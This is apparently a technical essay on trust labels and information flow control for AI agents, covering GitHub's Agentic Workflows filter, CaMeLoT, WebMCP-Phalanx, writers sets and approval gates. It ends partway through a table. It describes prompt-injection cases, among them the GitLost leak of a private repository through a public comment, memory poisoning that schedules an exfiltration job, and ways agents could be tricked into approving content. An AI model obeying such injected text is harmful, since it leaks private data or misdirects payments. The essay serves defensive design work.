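### A stranger's merged change and an owner's comment

On GitHub's scale, a stranger's change ranks above an owner's comment once a maintainer has merged the change. GitHub Next reasons that trust comes from maintainers' endorsements, and that a merged commit, which nobody can alter afterwards, deserves more trust than a comment on an issue.

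This ranking is reasonable for an agent that restructures code, since the merged code is what the project runs. But a merge doesn't show that anyone considered how comments in the code might affect an agent. The stranger can also usually edit the pull request's description after the merge, even though the commit is fixed. Because the level covers merged pull requests as well as commits, the gateway would need to detect later edits.

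The ranking is worse for an agent that carries out maintainers' requests. With the threshold at "merged", the agent can't see the owner's comments, and lowering it to "approved" lets in both the comments and the stranger's change. No threshold can admit the owner's comment and exclude the stranger's merged change, because a threshold admits everything above it. Blocking the stranger by name would work only for strangers the maintainers already distrust. In a partial order, the two items could be left unranked relative to each other, and each workflow could have its own list of accepted kinds.

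GitHub's Agentic Workflows gives the owner's comment the level "approved", while the GitHub MCP server's own labels mark it as untrusted. The table compares the two systems on several kinds of content.

| Content | Agentic Workflows | GitHub MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| File on the main branch of a private repository | Merged | Trusted |
| File on the main branch of a public repository | Merged | Untrusted |
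| Owner's comment on an issue in a public repository | Approved | Untrusted |
| Employee's issue in a private repository | Approved | Untrusted |
| Stranger's issue in a public repository | None | Untrusted |

The MCP server's labels depend on the kind of content and whether outsiders can contribute to it, whereas the five workflow levels depend on who wrote the item and whether a maintainer accepted it. No threshold on the five levels would reproduce the server's labels, because both files are "merged" but the server labels only the private one as trusted.

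For the owner's comment, "approved" is closer to the definition of trusted content, as long as the owner wrote all of it. But people often quote an earlier message when they reply, and a stranger's quoted paragraph would be approved along with the rest. The server's label is safe in that case, but it would also stop an agent from acting on a plain request by the owner. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything he posts from it is approved.

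### What the filter removed

GitHub runs these workflows on the repository where it develops them. In the week to 1 April 2026, the gateway removed content 439 times across 13 runs, according to GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026). Almost all the removed items were issues, and every item was below the required level of "approved".

Two workflows that sort issues accounted for 315 of the 439 removals. They ran on a schedule, and on every run they found the same outsiders' issues and failed to read them, so the 439 removals involved far fewer different items. The report does not identify any of these items as an attack, and it notes that the people who wrote them had not necessarily done anything wrong. It recommends approving or closing the issues that kept coming back.

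These sorting workflows evidently used a stricter threshold than the "unapproved" that GitHub recommends for such work. Lowering it to "unapproved" would have let through only about 22 per cent of what the gateway removed. All 439 removals carried a tag for "none", and 97 also carried one for "unapproved". Since the levels are cumulative, those 97 presumably involved contributors, and the other 342 involved people with no recognised link to the project. To read the rest, the agents would have needed a threshold of "none", which filters out only blocked users.

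The number of removals varies a lot from week to week. GitHub recorded 940 on 6 April alone, compared with about 67 a day over the week, while GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) lists 33 for the whole week to 18 May. This variation probably reflects which workflows ran, and with what thresholds, more than the number of attackers. The figures are useful evidence of how much the filter withholds from agents, but they provide little evidence of how many attacks it stops, because the gateway removes items by level without checking whether they contain an attack.

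### GitLost

In July 2026 the security firm Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack in which an agent running on Agentic Workflows published the contents of a private repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive but also asked for a file from a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment.

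A stranger's issue has the level "none", and the default threshold for a public repository is "approved", so it is unclear why the filter let the issue through. The published accounts don't establish what level this issue had. MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the configuration, including the integrity filter, but doesn't show the value of the variable that sets the threshold. The workflow's own settings don't specify a threshold, so the default may have applied.

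The issue's author is also unclear. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories, and MCP Directory adds that the researchers assigned the issue themselves. If they also wrote it from an account that owned the repository, the issue was approved and the filter passed it as designed, so the demonstration would not show that a stranger could get past the default threshold. If they used an outside account, either the threshold was lower than the default or the issue reached the agent by a route that the gateway didn't filter. The owner account seems more likely. Posting the same issue from an unconnected account, with the default threshold, would show whether a stranger could get past it.

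Integrity filtering does not control where private data may go, whatever the issue's level. The private file was approved, or even merged, so the filter did not remove it. GitHub Next says the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks confidentiality labels but doesn't yet enforce them.

The limits on the agent's actions didn't help either, because the leak required only a comment, which the workflow allowed the agent to post. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes further checks that moderate the text of each proposed change and remove secrets such as passwords. The check for secrets would not flag an ordinary project description.

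Microsoft's policy for the GitHub MCP server stops an agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private, so it would have blocked the comment. The server currently labels every issue untrusted, so the block would not have depended on who wrote this one. The five workflow levels would be less safe here, because they would label an issue by the repository's owner as approved, and a policy of this kind would then let the comment through unless it checked confidentiality separately.

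Some developers objected that Noma had caused the problem by giving the agent an access token that covered private repositories, against GitHub's advice. MCP Directory agrees that the token was Noma's choice, but argues that real organisations probably do the same, because one broad token is more convenient than many narrow ones. That is plausible, although Noma's test doesn't measure how common the practice is. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's newsletter, later stated that GitHub had updated its documentation.

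### CaMeLoT's four steps

CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's plan before any tool runs, ranks four origins of data from most to least trusted: the plan itself, the user's request, an external tool and the isolated model that reads untrusted content. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore trust the isolated model's output less than the untrusted text it reads.

This is stricter than the combining rule, which only requires the output to be no more trusted than the text. Lowering trust further makes some sense because a model can misread an email from an honest sender, for example by extracting 5 when the plumber wrote that he will come at 3.

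By the threshold argument, the fourth step matters only if some rule treats it differently from the third. Most of CaMeLoT's rules treat them the same, because both origins count as tainted. But one example rule, for an agent that responds to security alerts, distinguishes them. If a computer's name came from the isolated model, the plan must confirm the name before disconnecting that computer from the network. This guards against the model's mistakes as well as attacks.

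Nikolaou and colleagues also separate the plan from the user's request, and call a value "trusted" only if it comes from the plan itself. A value from the user is neither trusted nor tainted. A rule that requires a trusted recipient may therefore look equivalent to one that forbids a tainted recipient, but it is stricter because it also rejects recipients that come from the user.

The order also loses information. If the isolated model extracts an address from Alice's own note, the address gets the lowest level, the same as one from a stranger's email. FIDES would give the address from Alice's note the note's label. A two-part label could record where the text came from and whether a model had handled it. Each rule could then check the relevant part, but the labels would be only partially ordered. Nikolaou and colleagues allow for this by letting anyone who deploys CaMeLoT change the order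 and how values inherit from it.

### Three tiers for tools on a web page

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, propose three tiers for the tools that websites offer to agents through WebMCP. The browser assigns the tier, so the agent doesn't have to judge the tool itself:

- A green tool has a verified origin and behaves as it declared. The agent may use it directly.
- A yellow tool has a verified origin but declares that it changes something in its surroundings. A model without access to tools checks it first.
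- A red tool has no valid origin, or the browser has caught it breaking its declaration. The system isolates or blocks it, and this is the only tier at which it may ask the user.

A tool's tier can change during use. If a tool declared as read-only sends a network request, the browser immediately moves it to the red tier and attaches the new label to the tool's output.

The browser verifies origin by giving each script a credential for the tools it registers. Without the right credential, a script can't remove or replace another script's tool. In tests, this cut the success rate of such attacks from 100 per cent to zero.

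The origin check can't catch an attacker whose script runs on the same page as the site's own code. Browsers group scripts by the site whose page loads them, so a shop's own program and a compromised advertising script on its page share one origin. If the advertising script registers a malicious tool, it receives a valid credential. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the check therefore never rejects this attacker, even though their study assumes this kind of attacker. Adding more levels of trust would not help, because the browser has no record that distinguishes the two scripts.

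The second defence, a model that inspects the content, has to catch what the origin check misses. It blocked all 80 injections in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in data returned by tools. In the other two cases, the agent had called the tool before the inspection finished. Lee and colleagues also report that an attacker who knows the system can still get past the check on descriptions, and propose delaying every call until the inspection is complete.

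A tool's tier also says little about who wrote the text it returns, so a shop's tool for customer reviews could count as green.

### Grading actions by risk

WebMCP-Phalanx mixes a grade for sources with a grade for actions, because its yellow tier depends on what a tool does, not on who provides it. Keeping the two grades separate is clearer. Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes tiers for actions, with access that depends on the risk.

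Risk tiers can do much of the work of extra trust levels. Alice's assistant could keep its binary label and sort its actions into three groups:

| Action | Trusted context | Untrusted context |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Allow | Allow |
| Email a colleague | Allow | Ask Alice |
| Pay someone | Allow | Refuse |

After reading the plumber's email, the assistant could now send Bob the time of the visit once Alice agreed, but it would still refuse to pay the rent. The assistant has three possible responses even though the sources have only two labels.

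Actions are often easier to grade than sources. A company has a limited number of tools and can decide once that payments are riskier than searches, while new senders and web pages appear every day. Some tools need more than one grade. The same function can email Bob or an unknown address, and the second is riskier, so the grade has to depend on the arguments. GitLost shows that posting a comment, which sounds harmless, can be the most damaging thing an agent does if it can also read private files.

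Risk tiers can't be used to distinguish between two untrusted sources. In the table, the assistant asks Alice before emailing Bob both after reading the plumber's message and after reading a page by an unknown author. If she wants it to ask only after reading the page, the two sources need different labels.

### How many levels to use

Two levels are easier to audit than more, because an administrator only has to ask of each item whether someone outside the trusted group could have written it. Each extra level adds another boundary where an administrator can misclassify an item, and the levels' names can mislead people who didn't choose them. GitHub's own software-generated filtering report defines "unapproved" as content that someone had reviewed and rejected, but in the documentation the word means that a contributor wrote it. A maintainer who relied on the report might wrongly conclude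 that a person had already looked at those issues.

Having more than two levels of trust can leave fewer tasks blocked, as with GitHub's separate thresholds for sorting issues and changing code. There is little evidence of how much this helps. GitHub's figures count removed content, not failed tasks, and the middle level would have kept only about a fifth of that content. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks with two levels and then with three, and compare how many tasks it completed and how many attacks succeeded.

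Extra levels take less work when reliable records already exist. GitHub records who owns a repository, who has contributed to it and what a maintainer has merged, so its software can assign most levels without asking anyone. Alice's mailbox has no comparable ranking of her correspondents, and she is unlikely to keep one up to date by hand.

A designer should therefore start with two levels for sources, sort the actions by risk, and add a source level only after naming an action that the assistant would handle differently because of it. For Alice, the most useful addition is probably a middle level for authenticated mail from people she has chosen to write to before, whom the program can identify from her sent messages. The assistant could then tell Bob when the plumber is coming without asking Alice first, while payments would still require a fully trusted context.

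## Trust that depends on the person

Alice's sent mail shows whom she has chosen to write to, but her colleagues have written to other people. Suppose her employer runs one assistant for everyone, and Bob writes a project document. Alice works with Bob and is happy for the assistant to take meeting times from it. Dan is auditing Bob's expenses and doesn't want the assistant to do anything for him based on Bob's text. If the administrator labels the document trusted, the assistant may approve a claim for Dan because Bob wrote that it was fine. If the administrator labels it untrusted, the assistant can't use it to book Alice's meeting. Adding more trust levels would not help, because the document would still have the same level for Alice and Dan.

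The problem also arises with a single user. Alice trusts Bob about meeting times and her landlord about where to send her rent, but not the other way around. One solution is to store who could have written the text, and to wait until the assistant is about to act for a particular user before deciding whether to trust those people.

### Writers sets

A writers set is a label that lists every principal who could have contributed to the data. Costa and colleagues include it in FIDES as an alternative to the two-level label, with set union as the combining rule. If W(x) and W(y) are the writers sets of two items, anything derived from both has the label

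W(x) ∪ W(y).

Suppose Alice and Bob can edit one document, and Bob and Carol can edit another. If a model summarizes both, the summary's writers are everyone who can edit either document, namely Alice, Bob and Carol. Carol is included even if the summary seems to use only the first document, because the model read the second before writing the summary.

To use the label, the program also needs T(u, a), the set of people whom user u trusts for action a. The program allows the action if W ⊆ T(u, a), which means that every possible writer is in that set. The table applies this rule to the summary when the assistant is working for Alice.

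| Action | Whom Alice trusts for it | Can the summary drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a meeting | Alice, Bob and Carol | Yes |
| Email a customer | Alice and Bob | No, because Carol could have written part of it |
| Pay a supplier | Alice and the finance department | No, because Bob and Carol could have written part of it |

For one user and one action, a writers set gives the same decisions as a two-level label, because W(x) ∪ W(y) ⊆ T exactly when W(x) ⊆ T and W(y) ⊆ T. But a single stored writers set works for every user and every action, and it stays correct when Alice changes her mind. If she stops trusting Carol in June, a summary that the assistant saved in May with Carol in its writers set will fail the check, whereas a stored label of "trusted" would still pass.

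### A team of fifty

Now suppose Alice's team has fifty members and all of them can edit every document. Every document then has the same fifty possible writers, even a note that only Alice has ever opened, so the whole drive effectively has one label again. The assistant can act on a document only if Alice trusts all fifty people for that action. She might trust all of them for booking a meeting room but only three for payments, in which case no document on the drive could supply a payee.

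Narrower edit rights help less than one might expect, because the writers set of the assistant's context grows with every document it reads. Suppose Alice trusts 45 of the fifty for some action, and the writers of the documents in the context are a random sample of the team. The chance that she trusts all of them falls quickly:

| Different writers in the context | Chance that Alice trusts them all |
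|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 0% |

Results for real documents are probably better than this, because people who write together often work closely with the same colleagues. But an assistant that reads widely before acting will usually have read something by one of the five.

If the storage service keeps a complete history, the program could list only the people who actually edited a document, so Alice's note would have one writer. The team could also restrict editing on the few documents that matter most. If only three people can edit the list of suppliers' bank details, the assistant can use it for payments, as long as it keeps the rest of the drive out of its context during that task.

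### Labels with owners

A writers set depends on everyone agreeing about who could have written the data. They may disagree when the data passes between organisations, because Alice may have no reason to believe another company's record of who edited a file. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents labels designed for systems whose participants distrust one another and have no central authority. A longer article by Myers and Liskov, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), applies the model to integrity.

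Each principal states its own policy in the form "owner: writers". With the policy {Alice: Alice, Bob}, Alice guarantees that only she and Bob could have affected the data. A label can hold several policies, each a separate guarantee, and an empty label provides no guarantee.

Suppose the payment tool accepts an account number only if Alice guarantees that nobody except her and Bob could have affected it. The table adapts Myers and Liskov's examples to this rule.

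| Label on the account number | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {Alice: Bob} | Yes | Alice guarantees that only Bob could have affected it |
| {Alice: Bob, Carol} | No | Carol could have affected it |
| {Alice: Bob; Dan: Carol} | Yes | Alice's guarantee is enough, and Dan's makes no difference |
| {Dan: Bob} | No | Alice has guaranteed nothing |

In the third row, Alice and Dan disagree about who wrote the number. The label stores both views, and each person's tools use that person's view.

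A summary of two documents has a guarantee from Alice only if she gave one for each document. If she guarantees that only Bob affected one and only Carol affected the other, the summary gets {Alice: Bob, Carol}, the union of the two sets. If only Dan vouched for Carol's document, the summary has no guarantee from Alice. A program needs Alice's authority to add a guarantee in her name, so Bob can't declare his own text safe for her.

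Principals can also "act for" one another. If Dan can act for Alice, he has all her powers, and the tool would accept his guarantee in the last row. Members of a group act for the group, so a policy that names the finance department as a writer covers everyone in it. This shortens the list for a large team but doesn't reduce the number of people Alice has to trust.

The relation passes on all of a principal's powers or none. Alice can't let Dan vouch for suppliers' details without also letting him vouch for her landlord's, unless the system splits her into several principals, such as "Alice for suppliers" and "Alice for rent". Myers and Liskov suggest a more elaborate hierarchy of this kind to separate powers.

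They built the model into Jif, a version of Java in which programmers label the data and the compiler checks most of the labels before the program runs. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no finished program to check, so its software would have to apply the rules at every tool call.

### GitHub's tags for each repository

GitHub Next describes GitHub's filter for agents as an application of decentralised information flow control, the approach that Myers and Liskov began. The filter's tags can name a repository, so trust in a person can vary between projects. Suppose Carol is a collaborator on the company's web app but has no role in its payroll project. An issue she opens in the web app's repository gets the tag `approved:myorg/web-app`. An agent that requires `approved:myorg/payroll` would not see the issue, because an item must have every tag the agent requires.

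More tags mean more trust but a larger writers set means less, so under the combining rule a summary can keep only the tags that all its inputs share. If Carol later joins the payroll project and an agent summarises one approved item from each repository, the summary would have neither tag, even though she wrote both items and both projects trust her. A tag covering both repositories would prevent this.

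GitHub's tags depend on the project rather than the reader, so if two maintainers of the web app disagree about whether to trust Carol, an agent with the same settings treats her issues the same way for both. However, each workflow can have its own lists of trusted and blocked users, so a maintainer can trust someone for one purpose only, for example by adding the release manager's account to the trusted list for the workflow that prepares releases.

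### Trust in a person on a device

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a scheme for personal agents that run all the time, such as OpenClaw. These agents read chat groups and email, save memories, and schedule jobs on their owner's computer. OpenClaw's own threat model assigns trust by channel, and the only incoming channel it trusts is the owner's paired direct messages. Maloyan and Namiot consider trusting a whole channel too coarse, because some of the contacts who can use it may be untrusted.

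In one design, tags record the channel, principal and device that each piece of content came from. The agent's owner then decides which pairs of principal and device to trust, and each decision applies on every channel. If Alice trusts Bob on his work laptop, her agent trusts what he sends from it, whether by email or in a group chat. The agent still treats a stranger's messages in the same chat as untrusted.

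Anything the agent derives from several items gets all of their tags. The program allows a consequential action if the owner trusts all of the action's tags, and otherwise requires her approval of that exact action. In the main example, a stranger's email recommends a daily health check and includes a web address, and the agent saves this as a memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check, and the agent tries to schedule a job that sends data to the address. The program refuses because the job's tags include the stranger as well as the owner.

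The rule uses the same trusted pairs for every action, so Alice can't trust Bob for meetings without also trusting him for payments. A separate set of pairs for each action would fix this. The device is useful only when the agent can verify it, and an ordinary email doesn't reliably record the sender's device. The program counts everything the model has read during the session as a cause of the action, so one message from an untrusted person can make every later consequential action need approval.

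Maloyan and Namiot report no deployed system and leave measurement of the design's effectiveness and overhead to a later study. They have published code with 42 tests. In one, the program blocks the stranger's scheduled job, and in another it allows a job that involves only the owner. Such tests show that the rule works as written on a few cases. But 13 of the 42 only check that particular lines exist in OpenClaw's source code, and the part of the program that connects to the agent covers five of the ten points where the design requires a check.

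### Whether trust passes from Bob to Carol

Untrusted labels are designed to pass along a chain of derived data. If Bob copies Carol's text into his document and the assistant summarises the document, Carol should remain in the writers set throughout. Trust between people doesn't necessarily pass along in the same way, so Alice's assistant shouldn't trust Carol just because Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol.

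Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue that nobody needs to accept an account of trust in which Bob can add to Alice's trust assumptions without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. Alice could not then limit her own risks, because Bob could increase them whenever he liked.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which everyone is honest with Alice. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. He recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him. But Carol does it because she would like to go out with Bob, so Alice gets worse service. Bob's trust in Carol is justified, but it is poor evidence of how she will treat Alice.

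Christianson separates trust from reliance, which, unlike trust, passes from one person to the next. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether or not she knows it. The essay *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* makes the same distinction with an airline passenger, who relies on the pilot and therefore also on the ground crew. A writers set records reliance, because it lists everyone whose text could have affected the action. The set T(u, a) records whom the user trusts, and only the user should be able to add to it.

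The decentralised model doesn't fully meet this condition. Bob can let Carol act for him without asking Alice, and any policy in which Alice names Bob as a writer then covers Carol too. One defence is that someone with all of Bob's powers could write in his name anyway. But Alice should then be able to find out who acts for Bob before she names him, and Christianson points out that people are often unwilling to reveal whom they trust.

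The consequences can be much larger in a long chain. Christianson gives the example of a hierarchy of certification authorities, which are organisations that vouch for cryptographic keys. Someone who wants the key of another authority's client has to assume that every authority along the route trusts the next one. He concludes that each client has to trust the entire hierarchy.

### A message that Bob forwards

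Suppose Carol emails Bob her new account number and Bob forwards the message to Alice, who trusts Bob for payments but has never dealt with Carol. If the message's label lists only Bob as a writer, the assistant can pay Carol's account, although Alice never decided to trust her. If the label lists both Bob and Carol, the program refuses the payment. Bob may have good reason to trust Carol, but that doesn't show that Alice owes her money.

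Bob might add that he called Carol and confirmed the number. Alice would then be relying on his check, so the program needs to determine whether she trusts Bob to check account numbers. She could trust him to do this without trusting Carol at all.

The program often can't tell who wrote forwarded text, because anyone could have typed the names that appear in the message body. It can safely add "unknown" to the list of writers for any passage that appears to be forwarded, since a mistake would only make the label stricter than necessary. But if Bob pastes Carol's text without marking it, the label will list only Bob, and Alice's trust in him will extend to Carol's text only because the program has no record that she wrote it. Trusting Bob for payments therefore means trusting him to be careful with other people's text as well as honest in his own.

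### A stolen account

If a thief takes over Bob's email account and sends Alice a new account number, the writers set is still {Bob}, because the program identifies accounts, not the people using them. GitHub's filter has the same weakness if someone steals a maintainer's account. Refusing to treat trust as transitive doesn't protect Alice from this, because Bob didn't choose to trust the thief or pass anything on.

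Trust that varies by purpose limits the damage. If Alice trusts Bob only for meeting times, the thief can send her to the wrong meeting but can't redirect her rent. Maloyan and Namiot's pairs could also help if the thief uses his own computer, because Alice has not trusted Bob on that device, but they would not help if he has taken over Bob's laptop.

The risk from stolen accounts also grows with the number of people who can write to a document. Suppose each account has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 3 per cent for a document with three writers and 39 per cent for one with fifty. Alice may have good reason to trust all fifty colleagues, but a thief could still change the document through one of their accounts.

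Once Alice learns of the theft, she can remove Bob from her trusted sets, and everything with his name on its label immediately fails the check. This also blocks what he wrote before the theft, unless the label includes the date of each contribution. On GitHub, a maintainer can add the account to a workflow's list of blocked users, which overrides every other setting. Myers and Liskov assume that people rarely withdraw the right to act for someone, so a system based on their model would need a fast way to withdraw it.

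### A report by Bob's agent

Suppose Bob asks his own agent to compare suppliers. It reads their websites and some email, then saves a report to the shared drive using Bob's account. The drive shows Bob as the author, but he may not have read the report. The people who wrote the web pages and emails could have influenced its contents, so they belong in the writers set.

Alice's trust in Bob is even weaker evidence about this report than about the message he forwarded, because he at least chose to forward the message. Treating the agent as a separate principal called "Bob's agent" would let Alice trust Bob without trusting everything his software writes. But all the agent's reports would carry that same name, even though one based on Bob's notes deserves more trust than one based on the open web.

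It would be better for Bob's agent to save its context label with the report and for Alice's assistant to read that label. Both programs would then need to understand the same labels and identify people in the same way. Myers and Liskov warn that when two computers enforce the model separately, data sent out and back can lose its restrictions if the labels at the two ends of a connection don't match.

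Maloyan and Namiot's scheme keeps the tags on everything one agent writes, including the text of its tool calls. But the tags on newly arrived content come from the source the receiving gateway has authenticated. If Bob's agent emails the report to Alice, her agent would presumably tag it with Bob's name and device and lose the tags that identify the suppliers.

The software itself can also introduce errors or sabotage. Myers and Liskov give every function its own integrity label, since a routine meant to add two numbers might compute something else. They say the label should usually include the function's author as a writer. For Bob's agent, this would mean adding the developers of its software and plug-ins as writers. GitHub takes a simpler approach and counts some automated accounts, including its own Copilot, as approved. This may be a reasonable judgement about the software, but it doesn't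 show whose text the software had read.

### Evidence from working systems

There is very little evidence about how well per-person labels work for agents. Costa and colleagues define writers sets, but their example policies and tasks use only "trusted" and "untrusted" for integrity. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove that the LLMbda calculus is secure for any set of labels with a join. Their proof covers writers sets, but their main examples use only the marks "untrusted" and "secret".

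Garby and colleagues also tested an agent written in the calculus on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This is good evidence that an agent can do useful work while the program enforces labels, but the tasks concern one user's bank account and files, so they don't test trust that varies between people.

GitHub's filter is the closest of these systems to a deployed example. Its decisions depend on who wrote an item and in which repository, but GitHub Next doesn't report whether per-repository tags lead to better decisions than a single label. None of these works reports a trial in which two people's agents trusted the same text differently, or measures how many ordinary tasks writers sets would block in a real team.

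Until someone runs such a trial, writers sets make sense only where the lists are short and mistakes are serious. Alice's employer could use one for the supplier list, which only a few people may change, and keep a two-level label for the rest of the shared drive.

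## How untrusted content can be accepted after a check

Endorsement means raising the trust label of an item after a check or an approval. Without it, an assistant that follows the basic policy can never pay an invoice that arrived by email, because the payment details come from an untrusted message. Alice could type the account number into a new request, but that is also a kind of endorsement, and a poor one if she copies the digits without checking them.

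If the planning model has already read the plumber's email, endorsing the account number won't unblock the payment, because the decision to pay is still untrusted. The program should therefore keep the email in a variable hidden from the planning model and endorse only the values that the payment needs.

### What the content must not control

A check is worthless if the untrusted content can control it. The checker usually has to read the content, but the content must not determine who checks it, what evidence they use or what counts as a pass. Suppose the invoice includes a telephone number for confirming the plumber's bank details. If the invoice is forged, the fraudster will answer the call and confirm his own account, so Alice should ring the number she used to book the plumber.

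Pandey and colleagues apply the same condition to software. Before their system reads any untrusted evidence, it uses the user's request to set the operation, the transaction, which sources count, the permitted destinations and the maximum amount. Untrusted documents can only fill in the remaining details. Otherwise a fraudster could steer the agent towards a different transaction, and the wrong payment could pass every check.

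Language models are weak checkers by this standard, because the text they judge may also persuade them. Wang and colleagues describe using one model to guard another as a circular dependency.

### Yes-or-no answers from an isolated model

FIDES can limit what an isolated model returns. The planning model writes a question and specifies the type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software prevents the isolated model from writing any other type of answer.

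Costa and colleagues add the type to the answer's label, which becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), with ℓ the usual security label and μ the type. They order types by how much information each can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. Free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer, labelled (U, bool), to influence a consequential action but block untrusted free text, labelled (U, string), from doing so.

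In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in her last three emails and to create a calendar event if it finds one:

1. The program fetches the emails and hides them in variables.
2. The isolated model answers whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planning model opens the answer and sees only "yes" or "no".
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another hidden variable.
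5. The planning model creates the event from that variable without reading it.

A stranger who controls one of the emails can trigger an unwanted event or prevent a wanted one, but he can't send the planning model any instructions. The one-bit limit applies only to the decision, so the stranger can still control the details extracted in step 4, including the list of people to invite.

Even a yes-or-no answer from untrusted content can do harm if a harmful action depends on it. Suppose Alice tells the assistant to pay a builder £900 once his email confirms that the work is finished. Alice chose the account and the amount, but a false "yes" in the email would still release the money.

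Several small answers can also combine to convey a longer value. Twenty-seven yes-or-no answers are enough to specify any eight-digit account number, because 2²⁷ is more than 100 million. Their combined label would still be (U, bool), since joining bool with bool gives bool. This would be hard to exploit because the attacker doesn't choose the questions, but a cautious policy would also limit the number of answers in a session.

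Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version of FIDES they tested, so there are no measurements of how well typed answers work in it. Most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. The tests show the danger of opening hidden text without a fixed type. With policy checks off, FIDES, which could open its variables, let through 21 attacks. A version that never opened them let through none, and the basic planner let through 152.

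Typed answers also don't help much with a new account number, which doesn't fit into one bit. They could help with a regular bill if the isolated model had to choose from the payees Alice already uses.

### GitHub's approvals and refusals

A person can approve a whole text of any length. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers can raise an outsider's content to the "approved" level by putting the author on a list of trusted users, adding an approval label (a tag such as "human-reviewed") to an issue or pull request, or reacting to an item with a thumbs-up or a heart. Reactions count only if the maintainers turn the feature on and, by default, only if the reacting account is itself at the "approved" level or higher.

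Maintainers can also lower an item's level with a refusal label or a disapproving reaction, or block its author. GitHub Next gives the order in which the software applies most of these rules:

1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
2. A trusted author, an approval label or an endorsing reaction can raise it.
3. A disapproving reaction lowers it, even if another maintainer endorsed the item.
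4. Blocking the author overrides everything else.

GitHub's reference documentation adds that a refusal label overrides trusted users and approval labels, but not a block. It doesn't specify whether a refusal label also overrides endorsing reactions, although the other rules suggest that it would. Giving refusals priority is a good choice, because a mistaken refusal only hides an issue from the agent, while a mistaken approval could let in an attack.

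Before the agent starts, a workflow may run setup commands that fetch content from GitHub. A separate filter checks this content against the threshold but doesn't use the lists of trusted and blocked users or either kind of label. If a thief takes over a collaborator's account and the maintainers block it, the setup commands can still fetch the thief's posts. If the commands save those posts to a file, the agent might read them.

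Agents that add labels can break the condition on endorsers. GitHub Next's example configuration uses "triaged" as an approval label, which a sorting agent might add. A stranger could then write an issue that persuades the sorting agent to approve it for other agents. Maintainers should therefore prevent agents from adding any label that counts as an approval.

GitHub's documented rules also don't tie an approval to the text the maintainer read, so the software should withdraw the approval if the author later edits the issue.

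### Exact text in PerMIT

*PerMIT*, the memory design from October 2026, avoids the editing problem by having Alice approve exact text. When the agent tries to pass a hidden value to a sensitive tool, a gate shows her the value, its source and her original instruction. If she accepts, that exact text becomes trusted for that tool only, so an account number that differs by one digit needs a new approval.

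PerMIT comes with a proof that the user either typed every argument that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it in exactly that form for that tool. The Lean 4 proof checker has verified the core of this proof. The proof assumes that the program labels sources correctly and displays values faithfully.

In PerMIT, an approval lasts beyond the task and isn't tied to a purpose or to the call's other arguments. Suppose Alice approves the plumber's account number for the payment tool and types £900 as her rent. The agent could later pay £900 to the plumber without asking her, because both values have passed the check. It would be safer to tie each approval to an exact payee and amount, as Kekatos and colleagues propose, and to a single payment.

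The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in an agent's memory and the text takes effect in a later session. The table shows results across four models and different ways of deciding at the gate. The last column averages scores for seven kinds of memory task.

| Who decides at the gate | Attacks that succeeded | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: it accepts everything | 0–10% | 89–97% |
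| A simulated user who is always right | 0% | 89–97% |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 83–93% |
| Either of two small Qwen models | 0% | 71–87% |

Attacks on some undefended memories succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time, but few succeeded when stored text was hidden, even if the gate accepted everything. Hiding the text therefore seems to provide much of the protection. The model verifiers stopped the remaining attacks but usually lowered task scores. The tests did not include attackers who search for wording that fools a particular verifier, which is the main worry when a model does the checking. They also did not measure how carefully a person would decide.

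### How carefully people read approval requests

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while they run. The security of these systems depends on people reading the requests, and there is a lot of evidence that people often don't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

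*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the design of an approval request affects people's decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

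Eighty volunteers each saw one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
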